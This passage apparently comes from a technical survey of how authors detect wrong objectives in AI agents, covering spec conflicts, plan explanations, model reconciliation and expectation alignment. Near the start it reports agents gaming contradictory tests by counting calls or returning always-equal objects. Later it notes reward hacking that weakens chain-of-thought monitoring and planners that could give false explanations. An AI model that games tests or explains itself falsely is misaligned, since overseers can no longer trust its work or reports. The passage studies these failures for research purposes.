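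ImpossibleBench measures what agents do with conflicts that researchers have planted, but it doesn't look for conflicts in existing tasks. A formal conflict finder would do that. For the conflicting version, such a tool would need only the tests, because it could spot two that give the same input and expect different answers. The one-off version is harder because its tests agree with one another but conflict with the written task, so the tool would also need a formal version of that task. A trusted solution could partly replace the formal version, since any test it fails should be checked. The researchers checked the bug-fixing tasks this way.

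Agents may be able to pass even two contradictory tests. Some wrote code that counted its calls and gave a different answer the second time. Others returned an object whose equality check came out true for whatever the test compared it with. A conflict finder built on the assumption that a function always gives the same answer to the same input would correctly report that no honest solution exists, but it would miss these ways of passing.

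### Principles that contradict each other

Developers also write long documents that describe how their language models should behave, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts in these documents by generating difficult requests.

Researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. One request asked for a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. After filtering, they had more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

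Twelve models from four companies answered each request. For each scenario, another model wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and placed the twelve answers on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, taking the larger of the figures for the two values. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

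Models trained on the same document should disagree more where the document is unclear. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with OpenAI's published specification. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

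Some of these cases seem to be real conflicts. Under OpenAI's specification, models should assume the best intentions, but the specification also restricts dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, a model can break the first principle by refusing or the second by helping.

Disagreement is only indirect evidence of a conflict. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, at least one answer passed in about 90% of scenarios. When all five fail, the cause may be a fault the models share from training rather than a conflict. The judges also agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers traced most of the judges' disagreements to different readings of the principles. One judge accepted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution because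 it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because the omission made it inaccurate.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers have to settle such conflicts themselves. Their choices become part of the training signal, much as the parcel author's penalties settled the conflict between keeping the floor dry and delivering promptly.

A formal conflict finder could find the smallest set of principles that no answer can satisfy together, so the document's writers would know what to change. It would need a precise test for each principle and a description of all possible answers, and neither exists for a principle like "assume best intentions".

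A rough version might still be practical. For each request, a program could generate many different answers, have judges mark each one against each principle separately, and compute the minimal sets of principles that no answer satisfied together. Nobody appears to have tested this. Like a search near a learned policy, it could report a false conflict because it never generated an answer that satisfies every principle. It could also miss real conflicts when the judges agree only moderately.

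## Can an explanation show an author that the objective is wrong?

An author can also find out that an objective is wrong by asking why the agent does what it does. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of all 168 were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan.

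Planning researchers answer such questions in two main ways. A contrastive explanation compares the plan with an alternative that meets a condition set by the user. Model reconciliation looks for gaps in the user's knowledge that make the plan seem strange.

### Forcing the alternative

Krarup and colleagues' system produces a contrastive explanation in four steps:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the details, such as "Why does the robot cross the corridor, rather than not?"
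2. The system turns the question into a constraint ("the plan must not cross the corridor") and adds it to the planning model.
3. An ordinary planner solves the restricted problem.
4. The system shows the two plans side by side, with their costs, and highlights the differences.

Suppose the parcel author sees that the plan crosses the wet floor and asks this question. The planner returns the dry route, which scores 5, while the planned route scores 7. Both routes earn 10 for delivery, so the difference comes entirely from the dry route's two extra actions. The author can then see that the objective has no penalty for crossing the wet floor.

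Knox and colleagues applied the same preference check to driving rewards, but here the author doesn't have to think of the behaviours to compare. The planner finds both routes, and the author only has to question the first.

The comparison can point to different faults:

- If the alternative scores lower and the author still prefers it, the objective is probably missing something.
- If the alternative scores higher, the planner overlooked a better plan. This often happened on the harder problems in Krarup and colleagues' tests, even though a program had generated the questions at random.
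- If the planner finds no plan, the alternative may conflict with the goal, the model may be too strict, or the planner may have run out of time.

On problems from planning competitions, answering a question took a median of under 4 seconds of extra planning time. When the researchers asked 12 questions in a row, each adding a constraint to the earlier ones, the planner could still find a plan within five minutes for 20 of 30 problems.

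### Finding what the author doesn't know

The comparison shows that the wet route scores better, but not why the author didn't expect it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) traces such surprises to differences between the agent's model, Mᴿ, and the human's model, Mᴴ. The agent's plan π* is optimal in Mᴿ but not in Mᴴ.

An explanation is a set of changes to the human's model, each of which makes it agree with the agent's model on one point. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. If M′ is the human's model after the changes, the explanation is complete when

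C(π*, M′) = C*(M′).

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that leaves the person with no reason to expect a better plan.

To find one, the program writes both models as lists of small items, such as "the door is unlocked at the start" or "pick-up requires a clear block". It starts from the human's list and changes one item at a time to match the agent's. After each change, it checks whether the agent's plan has become optimal. It tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones, so the first set that works is as small as possible.

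In the parcel author's model, the door is locked. Changing it to unlocked makes the short route possible and therefore the best plan, so "the door is unlocked" is a complete explanation. An author who knows about the wet floor can work out the rest.

A complete explanation may stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and the minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person later learns that moving also requires crouching, they will expect a separate crouch action, and the plan will look wrong again.

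An explanation is monotonic if learning about the remaining differences between the models can never invalidate it. The smallest monotonic explanation for Fetch is that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch and that moving requires crouching.

To test the method, the researchers created human models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In Blocksworld models with 10 differences, complete explanations needed only 2 or 3 changes, and monotonic ones needed 3 to 5. But the search can be slow. On one Blocksworld problem, it took 18 seconds with 3 differences and nearly two hours with 10.

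The method also needs a file containing the human's model. If several models are possible, the program can search for changes that make the plan optimal in all of them, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes. Some researchers instead use the author's mistaken model to infer what the author intended.

The program also compares goals. Suppose the author's model contained the intended goal, "parcel at desk and floor untouched". Unlocking the door would no longer make the wet route optimal, because that route fails the goal. The explanation would also need to include the error in the objective, which is that the agent's goal doesn't mention the floor. But if somebody had already written down the intended goal, they could give it to the robot. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) applies reconciliation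 to the reward itself, for agents that cannot observe the whole state of their world.

### Explanations as debugging tools

Model reconciliation normally assumes that the agent's model is right and the person's understanding needs correcting. When someone is debugging a specification, however, the specification has to change until it matches what its writer meant. *D3WA+* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020) adapted explanations to this purpose in a tool for designing chatbots. The designer lists the chatbot's possible actions, with their requirements and outcomes, and a planner assembles the conversations.

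When a mistake left the planner without a solution, designers using an earlier version saw only a "no solution found" message. D3WA+ gives them three kinds of help:

- **A smaller model with the same problem.** The tool removes as many facts as it can while the model still has no solution. Removing facts never rules out a plan, so the full model can't have a solution until the small one does.
- **An example of a failure.** The tool finds a plan that works in a slightly simplified model and uses the validator VAL to show where it fails in the full one.
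- **An unreachable subgoal.** The tool names something that every plan must achieve but none can.

One example is a chatbot that helps people inspect cars. The designer has forgotten to record the result of the spark-plug check and left out the outcome that lets the chatbot take the lead in the conversation. After the designer fixes the first error in the small model, and then in the full one, the chatbot works only while the user leads. The designer then enters a conversation led by the chatbot and asks D3WA+ why it is not a solution. D3WA+ forces this conversation into the model, finds that no plan contains it, and produces another small model that isolates the second error.

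The researchers planted errors in three chatbots. The small models contained 12–15% of the original conditions for the car chatbot, and between 3 and 61 of more than 2,000 conditions for one that recommends credit cards. That is far less to read, but the researchers didn't test whether designers found the errors faster.

These errors all made the model too strict. The parcel author has the opposite question, and wants to know why the robot's plan is a solution. To answer this, D3WA+ uses existing methods that show how each step of a plan makes later steps possible. On the wet route, the open door lets the robot into the corridor, which leads to the desk. This explanation is accurate but doesn't mention the floor.

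RADAR, a decision-support system for people who make plans, lets users challenge it. Bercher and colleagues describe how a user can overrule a fact that an explanation cites, which corrects the system's model where the two disagree. They warn that the user isn't always right. The parcel author, for example, might wrongly overrule "the door is unlocked". The planner would then return the dry route, and the author would approve a reward that still sends the real robot across the wet floor. To prevent this, someone has to check whether the real door is locked.

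An extension, *RADAR-X* (2020), lets the user propose all or part of an alternative plan. It builds its explanation around this proposal, and also infers the user's unstated preferences from it and uses them to suggest revised plans. This is closer to what the parcel author needs, because the error in the parcel objective is a missing preference.

### What user studies have measured

Several of the user studies measured how participants felt about the explanations, not whether participants found mistakes. In an early RADAR survey in *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (2016), all 7 participants considered the system's suggestions and alerts relevant.

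Krarup and colleagues ran a larger study with 20 volunteers, who had to understand a plan for moving pallets around a warehouse. Ten used the full system. The other ten saw the original and alternative plans without highlighted differences or costs. When given statements that the explanations were satisfying, the first group's median response was "somewhat agree" and the second group's was "neutral". Both groups saw alternative plans, so the study shows the benefit of these additions, not of contrastive explanation itself. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a comparison of 20 people with that test. The analysis appears to treat every answer as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants also wanted more reasons, and one expected an argument for choosing one thing over another.

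A person can be satisfied with an explanation and still miss an error, so studies that measure performance are more useful here. Muslimani and colleagues found that their alignment score helped 11 practitioners pick better rewards. They also asked the practitioners which kind of help they preferred, and 64% liked seeing the reward function alone least. One participant valued seeing which example behaviours the reward ranked correctly.

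*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested whether people can find faults in trained agents. Its tool, ASQ-IT, records an agent's behaviour in simulation and lets users search the recordings. In early trials, people typed requests in their own words, such as "The Frog can jump longer", which were often too vague for a program to use. In the final version, users choose from menus how a clip starts, how it ends and what changes in between. For the parcel robot, a user could ask for clips that start with the floor untouched, end with the parcel on the desk and show the floor being touched in between. In the fault-finding test, users did better with these searches than with videos that summarise the agent's behaviour.

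Studies can also measure both. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) scores the reward a robot learns from people's answers separately from their ratings of how easy the questions were and whether they understood the purpose.

### Explaining a learned reward

When a program learns a reward from examples, the author has no formula to read, but the program can generate an explanation of which features of a situation raise or lower the reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses such explanations to look for errors in the reward.

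The main example is a self-driving car that learns from recorded trips. In every recording with a dog, a person is walking it. The car could learn a reward for stopping for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, and all three would fit the data. A tester asks the car to explain its reward for a scene with a person and a dog. If the explanation shows that the dog has little weight, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a dog on its own, even though no recording shows a dog alone.

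If the tester rejects an explanation, the program shows another from a different reward that also fits the data, and the tester says which is closer to the right reasoning. The program then drops every reward that is inconsistent with the answer. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Mahmud and colleagues prove that *k* comparisons between random explanations remove, on average, 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the candidates. Seven comparisons would remove over 99% on average, but this figure is idealised because real explanations aren't random.

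They tested the method in five small simulated domains. One, WaterWorld, has almost the same ambiguity as the wet corridor. The water is always in the same places during training, so the training data can't distinguish avoiding water from avoiding those places. The standard method often learned to avoid the places. When the water moved, its policy earned an average of −6.33, whereas a policy trained with feedback on explanations earned 2.00, the best possible. For the simpler rewards, using more than 128 recorded trips didn't improve accuracy, because the extra trips contained no new situations.

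The type of explanation matters. In the dog-walking domain, feedback on explanations that showed how strongly a feature affects the score, but not in which direction, produced an average of −15.6. This was much worse than the −4.19 of the method without explanations. When the explanations included the direction, the average was −2.01, against a best possible −2.00. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester's feedback is accurate and report no human participants, so these results don't show how well people would do.

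In more recent work, the robot decides what to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but passes a laptop at varying distances. Either they don't care about the laptop or they were concentrating on the cup.

The demonstrations can't settle which. In Merker and colleagues' model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

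exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. θᵢ and βᵢ appear only as a product, so if βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the data equally well.

The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. A language model helps rule out features nobody would care about. The robot tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with this in mind. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, such requests led to significantly more accurate rewards than random requests or passively collecting more data. People also gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than after only watching the robot. This is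 more direct evidence than a satisfaction rating because it measures the learned reward.

### Accepting the wrong plan

Reconciliation succeeds, by definition, when the agent's plan is optimal in the person's updated model, so it can justify a bad plan as easily as a good one. An author who learns that the door is unlocked may remember the wet floor and correct the reward, or may be pleased that the parcel will arrive sooner and leave the reward as it is.

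A minimal explanation also omits anything that the written objective doesn't cover. Suppose the author doesn't know the floor is wet. In the agent's model, wetness affects no precondition, cost or goal, so it doesn't affect which plan is optimal. Even a monotonic explanation will mention the door but not the water. This is a serious weakness for finding missing terms in an objective, because the author most needs to hear about the consequences that the objective leaves out.

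A contrastive explanation could avoid this by listing every fact that differs between the two plans' final states, as well as comparing their scores. For the parcel robot, the list would include "floor untouched" whether or not it is part of the reward. The list would be long in a detailed model, and nobody appears to have tested this approach.

Explanations can also be false. Chakraborti and colleagues require every change to agree with the agent's model, and point out that without this rule a planner could give explanations it knows to be untrue. Bercher and colleagues mention a later method that generates such "lies" by choosing changes without reference to the agent's model. The person receiving an explanation can't tell whether it is true without checking the facts.

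### Questions nobody asks

An explanation covers only the behaviour that someone asks about. In the warehouse study, participants with the full system asked 5.1 questions on average, but a long plan may have hundreds of steps. A program could generate the questions instead, by removing each action from the plan in turn and reporting the alternatives that are only slightly worse according to the objective. Krarup and colleagues generated questions automatically for their speed tests, though not to look for errors. Merker and colleagues' robot partly avoids the problem because it brings up features that the person hasn't mentioned.

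Even a thorough review of one plan doesn't cover other situations. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper on helping people judge whether a retrained agent has improved, notes that a policy is hard to summarise with a few recorded runs. It builds on earlier work that highlights situations where two policies behave differently. An author who had just added a penalty for wet floors could use such highlights to see what else the penalty changed.

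### Reasons and causes

A planner's explanation comes from the same model that produced the plan, but a neural policy may choose its actions without such a model. Comparing returns still shows which behaviour the reward favours, which is enough to expose the error in the parcel reward. It doesn't show why the policy behaves as it does. The cause may be too little exploration, as with the Q-learning agent that dived into pits.

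Language models can write out their reasoning, but the written reasons may not be what caused their behaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared models trained on a correct reward with models trained on a misspecified one, and found that the misspecified reward made the written reasoning less useful for detecting reward hacking. An author who relied on that reasoning would therefore have less evidence of the error when the reward was wrong.

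## What if the author misunderstands what the agent can do?

The parcel author's reward works well in a building where the door is locked. Two methods from 2024 treat this kind of mistake as evidence. If a program has a description of the building the author had in mind, it can work out what the objective would have produced there, then look for a way to give the author the same outcome in the real building. (Model reconciliation would correct the author's beliefs instead.)

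### Recovering a goal from the author's plan

The simpler method applies to planning problems. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the author has written only part of the goal but has also supplied a plan that the author believes would work. The tea drinker, for example, asks for tea and describes climbing a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but the plan still contains information about what the person wants.

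Asking "is that all you want?" wouldn't help, because the author omitted facts that they took for granted. Nobody thinks to specify that tea contains water. The robot can, however, ask about one fact at a time, and the method tries to keep these questions few:

1. Run the author's plan in the author's model. The final state must contain the full goal, because the author believes the plan achieves it.
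2. Look for a plan in the robot's own model that makes every fact in that final state true. If one exists, use it without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, ask which facts matter, starting with those whose answers are most likely to settle whether the goal is achievable.
4. Stop when a plan achieves every fact that the author has confirmed or not yet ruled out, or when no plan achieves all the confirmed ones.

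To estimate whether a fact *f* belongs to the goal, the method checks whether *f* would explain the length of the author's plan:

p(f is in the goal) ∝ exp(−β |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|).

C counts actions, πᴴ is the author's plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the author's model that achieves both the stated goal and *f*. A larger β means assuming that the author plans more carefully. Tea made from the nearest leaves needs no ladder, so the stated goal can't explain why the author's plan uses one. Either "good leaves" or "ladder used" could explain it, so the robot still has to ask. It asked 4.2 questions on average in this example.

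The parcel author's plan is the long route. In the author's model, this plan ends with the parcel at the desk, the floor untouched and the door locked. The robot has no key, so it asks whether the door has to be locked. Once the author says no, the dry route achieves everything else. The author never had to think of the floor, and may also gather from the question that the door is open.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 planning-competition problems. They deleted one fact from each goal and created the author's model by randomly removing preconditions and delete effects. The robot needed no questions in 13 problems. It asked about more than half of the candidate facts in 11 of the other 12, and about 84–95% of them in Blocksworld. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from step 2, and there is little sign that the order of the questions helped.

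### Expectations about where the agent goes

Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, an early version of the *Expectation Alignment* paper, extend the idea to rewards. They define an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits certain states. Formally, it is a triple ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩, where Sₑ is a set of states, O is a comparison such as "=" or ">", and *k* is a number. The parcel author has two expectations:

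- ⟨{wet floor}, =, 0⟩: the robot never visits the wet floor.
- ⟨{desk}, >, 0⟩: the robot visits the desk.

Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. With γ = 0.9, if a robot steps onto the wet floor on its second move and leaves on its third, its visit frequency there is 0.9² = 0.81, which violates the first expectation.

A reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy the author thinks the agent might choose meets all the expectations in the author's model. It is misspecified if, in the agent's model, at least one optimal policy violates an expectation. The original parcel reward is both human-sufficient and misspecified.

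An author could list expectations instead of writing a reward. Sreedharan and Mechergui argue that a reward is often much shorter, and that people's lists would also leave out states they think are impossible.

### Can one reward be right in both models?

Sreedharan and Mechergui state a theorem that sometimes no reward is correct in both the author's model and the agent's. They prove it in the published version of the paper with the example of the two mixed-up switches. The author thinks the left switch leads to the safe state, but the right one does. A reward that makes the agent press the left switch is therefore correct only in the author's model, while one that makes it press the right switch is correct only in reality.

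This argument works only if the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. If the reward can depend on where the agent ends up, a reward of 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one is right in both models. The agent presses the left switch in one model and the right switch in the other.

The same remedy works whenever there is one required state and any number of forbidden ones, provided that both models allow the agent to meet the expectations. The author rewards the required state and penalizes the forbidden ones heavily enough. In the parcel example, a penalty of 3 for the wet floor is right whether or not the door is locked, and the author could have written that reward but saw no reason to.

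The theorem is still true, because two required states can cause a real conflict. Suppose a robot has to visit both the post room and the front desk, and its reward depends only on which room it is in each minute. The author thinks the entrance leads to the post room, and that a one-way door leads from there to the desk. In fact, the entrance leads to the desk, and the one-way door leads from there to the post room.

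In the author's model, the desk has to give more reward per minute than the post room, or the robot could do equally well by staying in the post room forever. In the real building, the post room has to give more, or the robot could do equally well by staying at the desk. No pair of rewards satisfies both conditions, so a method that searches for one true reward over rooms will fail. The expectation "visit both rooms" applies in both the model and the real building.

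### Inferring the expectations from the reward

The algorithm assumes that each expectation either forbids a state or requires a visit to it, and that the program has the author's model. It also assumes that the reward works as intended in that model. If so, no optimal policy there visits a forbidden state, and every optimal policy visits all the required ones. This gives two lists of candidates:

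- **Possibly forbidden:** states that no optimal policy in the author's model visits.
- **Possibly required:** states that every optimal policy in the author's model visits.

The algorithm finds them with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. The variables x(s, a) are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. For every state, they must satisfy

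Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s).

The second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′, and δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 otherwise. The equation means the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Maximising Σ x(s, a) r(s) under these constraints gives the best return, V*.

For each state, the algorithm then considers only the policies whose return is V*. If none of these policies ever visits the state, the state is possibly forbidden. If all of them visit it, it is possibly required.

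Another linear program searches for a policy in the agent's model that respects both lists. If there isn't one, the agent asks the author about the states that prevent it. States that the author confirms become firm constraints, and the agent removes the others from the lists. The process repeats until the program finds a policy or the confirmed constraints rule out every policy.

### A gap in the printed program

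The last program gives each state on the lists a shortfall *d*, which can't be negative, and makes the total shortfall as small as possible. Writing x(s) for the total frequency of visits to *s*, the constraints in Sreedharan and Mechergui are:

- x(s) − d = 0 for each possibly forbidden state
- x(s) + d ≥ 0 for each possibly required state

The constraint on forbidden states works because any visit creates a shortfall, but the constraint on required states has no effect. Neither x(s) nor *d* can be negative, so it holds even if the agent never visits the state. The constraint for states that the author has confirmed as required, x(s) ≥ 0, has the same fault. Taken literally, the program allows a parcel robot to never leave its starting position, and it never queries the author about a required state.

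Replacing 0 with a small positive number ε on the right-hand side fixes this. ε has to be small enough for distant states, since a single visit after *n* moves contributes only γⁿ. But if ε is very small, a policy that delivers one parcel in a hundred also passes. That policy meets the expectation "more than 0", so an author who wants reliable delivery needs a higher limit.

The text describes the intended requirement correctly, so this may be only a slip in the printed formulas. Only the code Sreedharan and Mechergui supplied with the paper can show which constraint the experiments used. The paper says its method guarantees policies without violations, but the results don't settle the question because they don't include how many violations occurred.

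### The parcel robot again

Suppose the program uses the corrected constraint, and the dry hall on the long route counts as one place. In the author's model, the door is locked, so every optimal policy goes from the start through the hall to the desk. These three places are possibly required, and the doorway and the wet floor are possibly forbidden. In the real building, the long route still visits the first three and avoids the other two, so the robot takes it without asking any questions.

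Now suppose builders close the hall. The robot can no longer respect both lists, so it asks:

| Round | Question | Author's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the doorway off limits? | No |
| 1 | Is the wet floor off limits? | Yes |
| 1 | Does the robot have to go through the hall? | No |
| 2 | Does the robot have to reach the desk? | Yes |

No policy can satisfy these answers, so the robot reports that it can't meet the author's expectations. By answering, the author has also supplied the constraint missing from the reward.

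While the hall was open, the robot behaved well and the author learned nothing, but the reward was still wrong. Another agent trained on it would cross the wet floor. The method also makes the robot avoid harmless shortcuts. Even if the corridor were dry, the robot would take the long way round, because no plan in the author's model uses the door.

An engineer could also use the lists to check a reward before training. A planner would find the best policies for the reward in the agent's model and report any possibly forbidden states they visit. In this example, those are the doorway and the wet floor. The reported states would supply properties for the counterexample searches to check, which somebody would otherwise have to think of. Nobody appears to have tested this use.

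### Results on grid worlds

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with four grid sizes for each kind and five random versions of each size. The largest grid was 12 by 12. The ranges below show the lowest and highest averages among the four sizes.

| Domain | What the author's model gets wrong | Questions asked | Expectations violated by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
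| Walkway | Leaves out a moving walkway | 2.2–14.3 | 1.6–3.6 |
| Obstacles | Has incorrect information about obstacles | 2.4–11.8 | 1.4–6.0 |
| Four rooms | Treats some usable doors as unusable | 1.4–4.4 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Puddle | Puts some terrain in the wrong place | 2.4–5.0 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Maze | Has the wrong paths | 1.7–7.5 | 1.0–1.5 |

The 14.3 questions came from an 11-by-11 grid, so the algorithm asked about roughly 12% of the cells. The slowest average was 225 seconds. A program answered every question correctly. The policies came directly from the linear programs, so the experiments test whether the method can handle faulty rewards, but not whether it works with agents that learn.

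The paper compares the algorithm with two older methods. Minimax-regret querying, from 2018, chooses questions about possible side effects by comparing how badly policies could turn out. Here it could ask about two features at a time and started with no information about which ones mattered. It solved no problem within 30 minutes, which Sreedharan and Mechergui attribute to the exponential number of policies it has to compare. That explanation makes sense for a large grid, but the smallest mazes had only nine cells. If each cell is one feature, there are just 512 combinations of features that might matter, so the failure on those mazes may be due more to the implementation than to the method. The results also don't show how many questions the method would have asked.

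### Inverse reward design

The other baseline was a modified form of inverse reward design. In the original method, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. The weights in the written reward are w̃, the true weights are *w*, and φ(ξ) lists the features of a trip ξ, such as how much grass it crosses. The method assumes that

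P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β E[w · φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation is over the trips that w̃ produces in the designer's environment. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate *w*.

If two candidate rewards differ only in features that never come up in the designer's environment, the written reward can't distinguish them, so the agent stays uncertain and plans for the worst case. In the experiments, the designer wrote rewards for maps of dirt and grass, and the agent then faced maps that were 5% lava. An agent that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while an agent using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method worked even when the agent had only raw sensor readings and no "lava" feature, but it worked less well when a classifier had already labelled each square as dirt,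 grass or target.

The original method would probably handle the parcel robot. In the building with the locked door, no trip crosses the wet floor, so penalties of 0, 3 and 10 all fit the written reward equally well. With the worst-case penalty of 10, the wet route returns 7 − 10 = −3, so the robot takes the dry route, which returns 5.

The modified baseline removes the probabilities and worst-case planning from inverse reward design. It gives a fixed positive reward to every possibly required state and a fixed negative reward to every possibly forbidden one, and maximises the total. It also works without queries, while expectation alignment gets true answers to its queries. The baseline's violations show that guessing from the two lists of states isn't enough, but they are weak evidence that expectation alignment does better than inverse reward design.

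A fairer test would also give the original method the author's model and let it ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be important, partly because worst-case planning makes an agent avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as the lava. Their method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward.

A program can also use uncertainty about the reward to choose what the designer sees next. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the program proposes environments that could expose flaws in the reward, and the designer revises the reward after seeing them. With a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one useful environment, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. For the parcel author,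 the useful environment would be a building with the door open, if the program's options included one.

### Rewards that are wrong even in the author's model

Expectation alignment assumes that authors write rewards that work in the world they imagine. In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on what happens when designers tune rewards by trial and error. Booth et al. (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, partly by observing 30 expert practitioners. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, although the learning algorithm maximises total reward over time, and this led them to write rewards that specified the wrong task. In separate experiments, the ranking of rewards by the resulting performance changed a great deal when the training setup changed, so a reward tuned for one algorithm can fail with another.

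If the author misunderstands what the agent can do, the expectation algorithm would give badly wrong results. In Klassen's version of the bicycle example, riding forward and back gains a point each time, so an agent that values future points enough never reaches the destination. No optimal policy in the author's model visits the destination, so the algorithm lists it as possibly forbidden.

An appendix by Sreedharan and Mechergui allows for authors who predict the agent's behaviour imperfectly. It considers every policy that the author might reasonably expect and treats better policies as more likely. A state is possibly forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and possibly required if at least one visits it. Many states would be both possibly forbidden and possibly required, so the agent would probably have to ask many more questions. The experiments don't include this version.

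### When nobody has the author's model

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the program already has the author's model. If someone had written that model down, an engineer could compare it with the real building and just tell the author about the door.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, a follow-up by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, presents a method that needs only a set of possible models. It looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal passes through. In one example, a tourist asks for directions to a museum and expects to go through the city centre, which they want to see. They don't mention this because they don't know that the metro goes underneath. The method collects the bottlenecks from all the possible models and works out which combinations the robot can visit. It then plans how to identify the person's unstated goals with as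 few questions as possible.

On 8-by-8 grids, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average in three of the four domains, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In the four-rooms domain, both asked 3.2. Working out the combinations took more than five minutes, even with only 64 states. The designer can make the set of possible models as broad as they like, but a broader set may contain more bottlenecks to ask about.

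This method finds places the author thinks the robot must pass through, but not places the author thinks it can't reach. In the parcel author's model, the hall is a bottleneck and the wet floor isn't. While the hall is open, the robot goes through it and stays dry. If builders close the hall, the robot asks only whether it has to go through the hall. The author says no, and the robot crosses the wet floor.

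Tulli and colleagues also ran a study in which 54 people each watched one robot ask every question and another ask a single targeted one. Thirty-seven preferred the robot that asked one question. The study measured which robot people would buy, not whether the robot met their unstated goals.

More worryingly, participants gave the response that matched the best execution only 68% of the time, making about 4 mistakes on average. Nearly everyone got a question about loading coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues interpret the mistakes as a sign that people's assumptions differ from the robot's model, the problem their method is meant to solve. But their method, like both 2024 methods, assumes every answer is correct. A wrong "no" removes a requirement, and the robot never asks about it again.

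Expectation alignment is also hard to scale because it solves two linear programs for each state. That is manageable for 144 grid cells, but a model with a million states would need about two million programs, each with about a million flow constraints. The method also needs a list of states, which neural networks that act on images or text don't have.

The author and the agent also have to share a vocabulary. Sreedharan and Mechergui allow the agent's model to be more detailed, as long as each of its states corresponds to one of the author's. Suppose the hall is sometimes wet, but the author's model doesn't include this. "Dry hall" and "wet hall" then both correspond to "hall", which is possibly required, so the robot walks through the water without asking.

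### Mistaken beliefs in preference labels

Authors who compare behaviours instead of writing a reward can make the same kind of mistake. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a choice between two paths, one better for a perfect agent and the other better for an agent that makes errors. A person who overestimates the agent will prefer the first path, and training on that preference can produce a worse policy. In a human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their alignment score for rewards can also mislead designers if a person's stated preferences don't reflect what that person believes.

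### Changing the environment instead

An engineer can also change the environment to fit the author's beliefs. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) measures the difference between the final state a robot reaches and the one the person expected, using upper and lower bounds where it can't calculate the exact difference. It then looks for the smallest set of changes to the environment that would reduce this difference. In the parcel example, the only change needed is to lock the door.

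## Can tests of a trained policy reveal that its objective is wrong?

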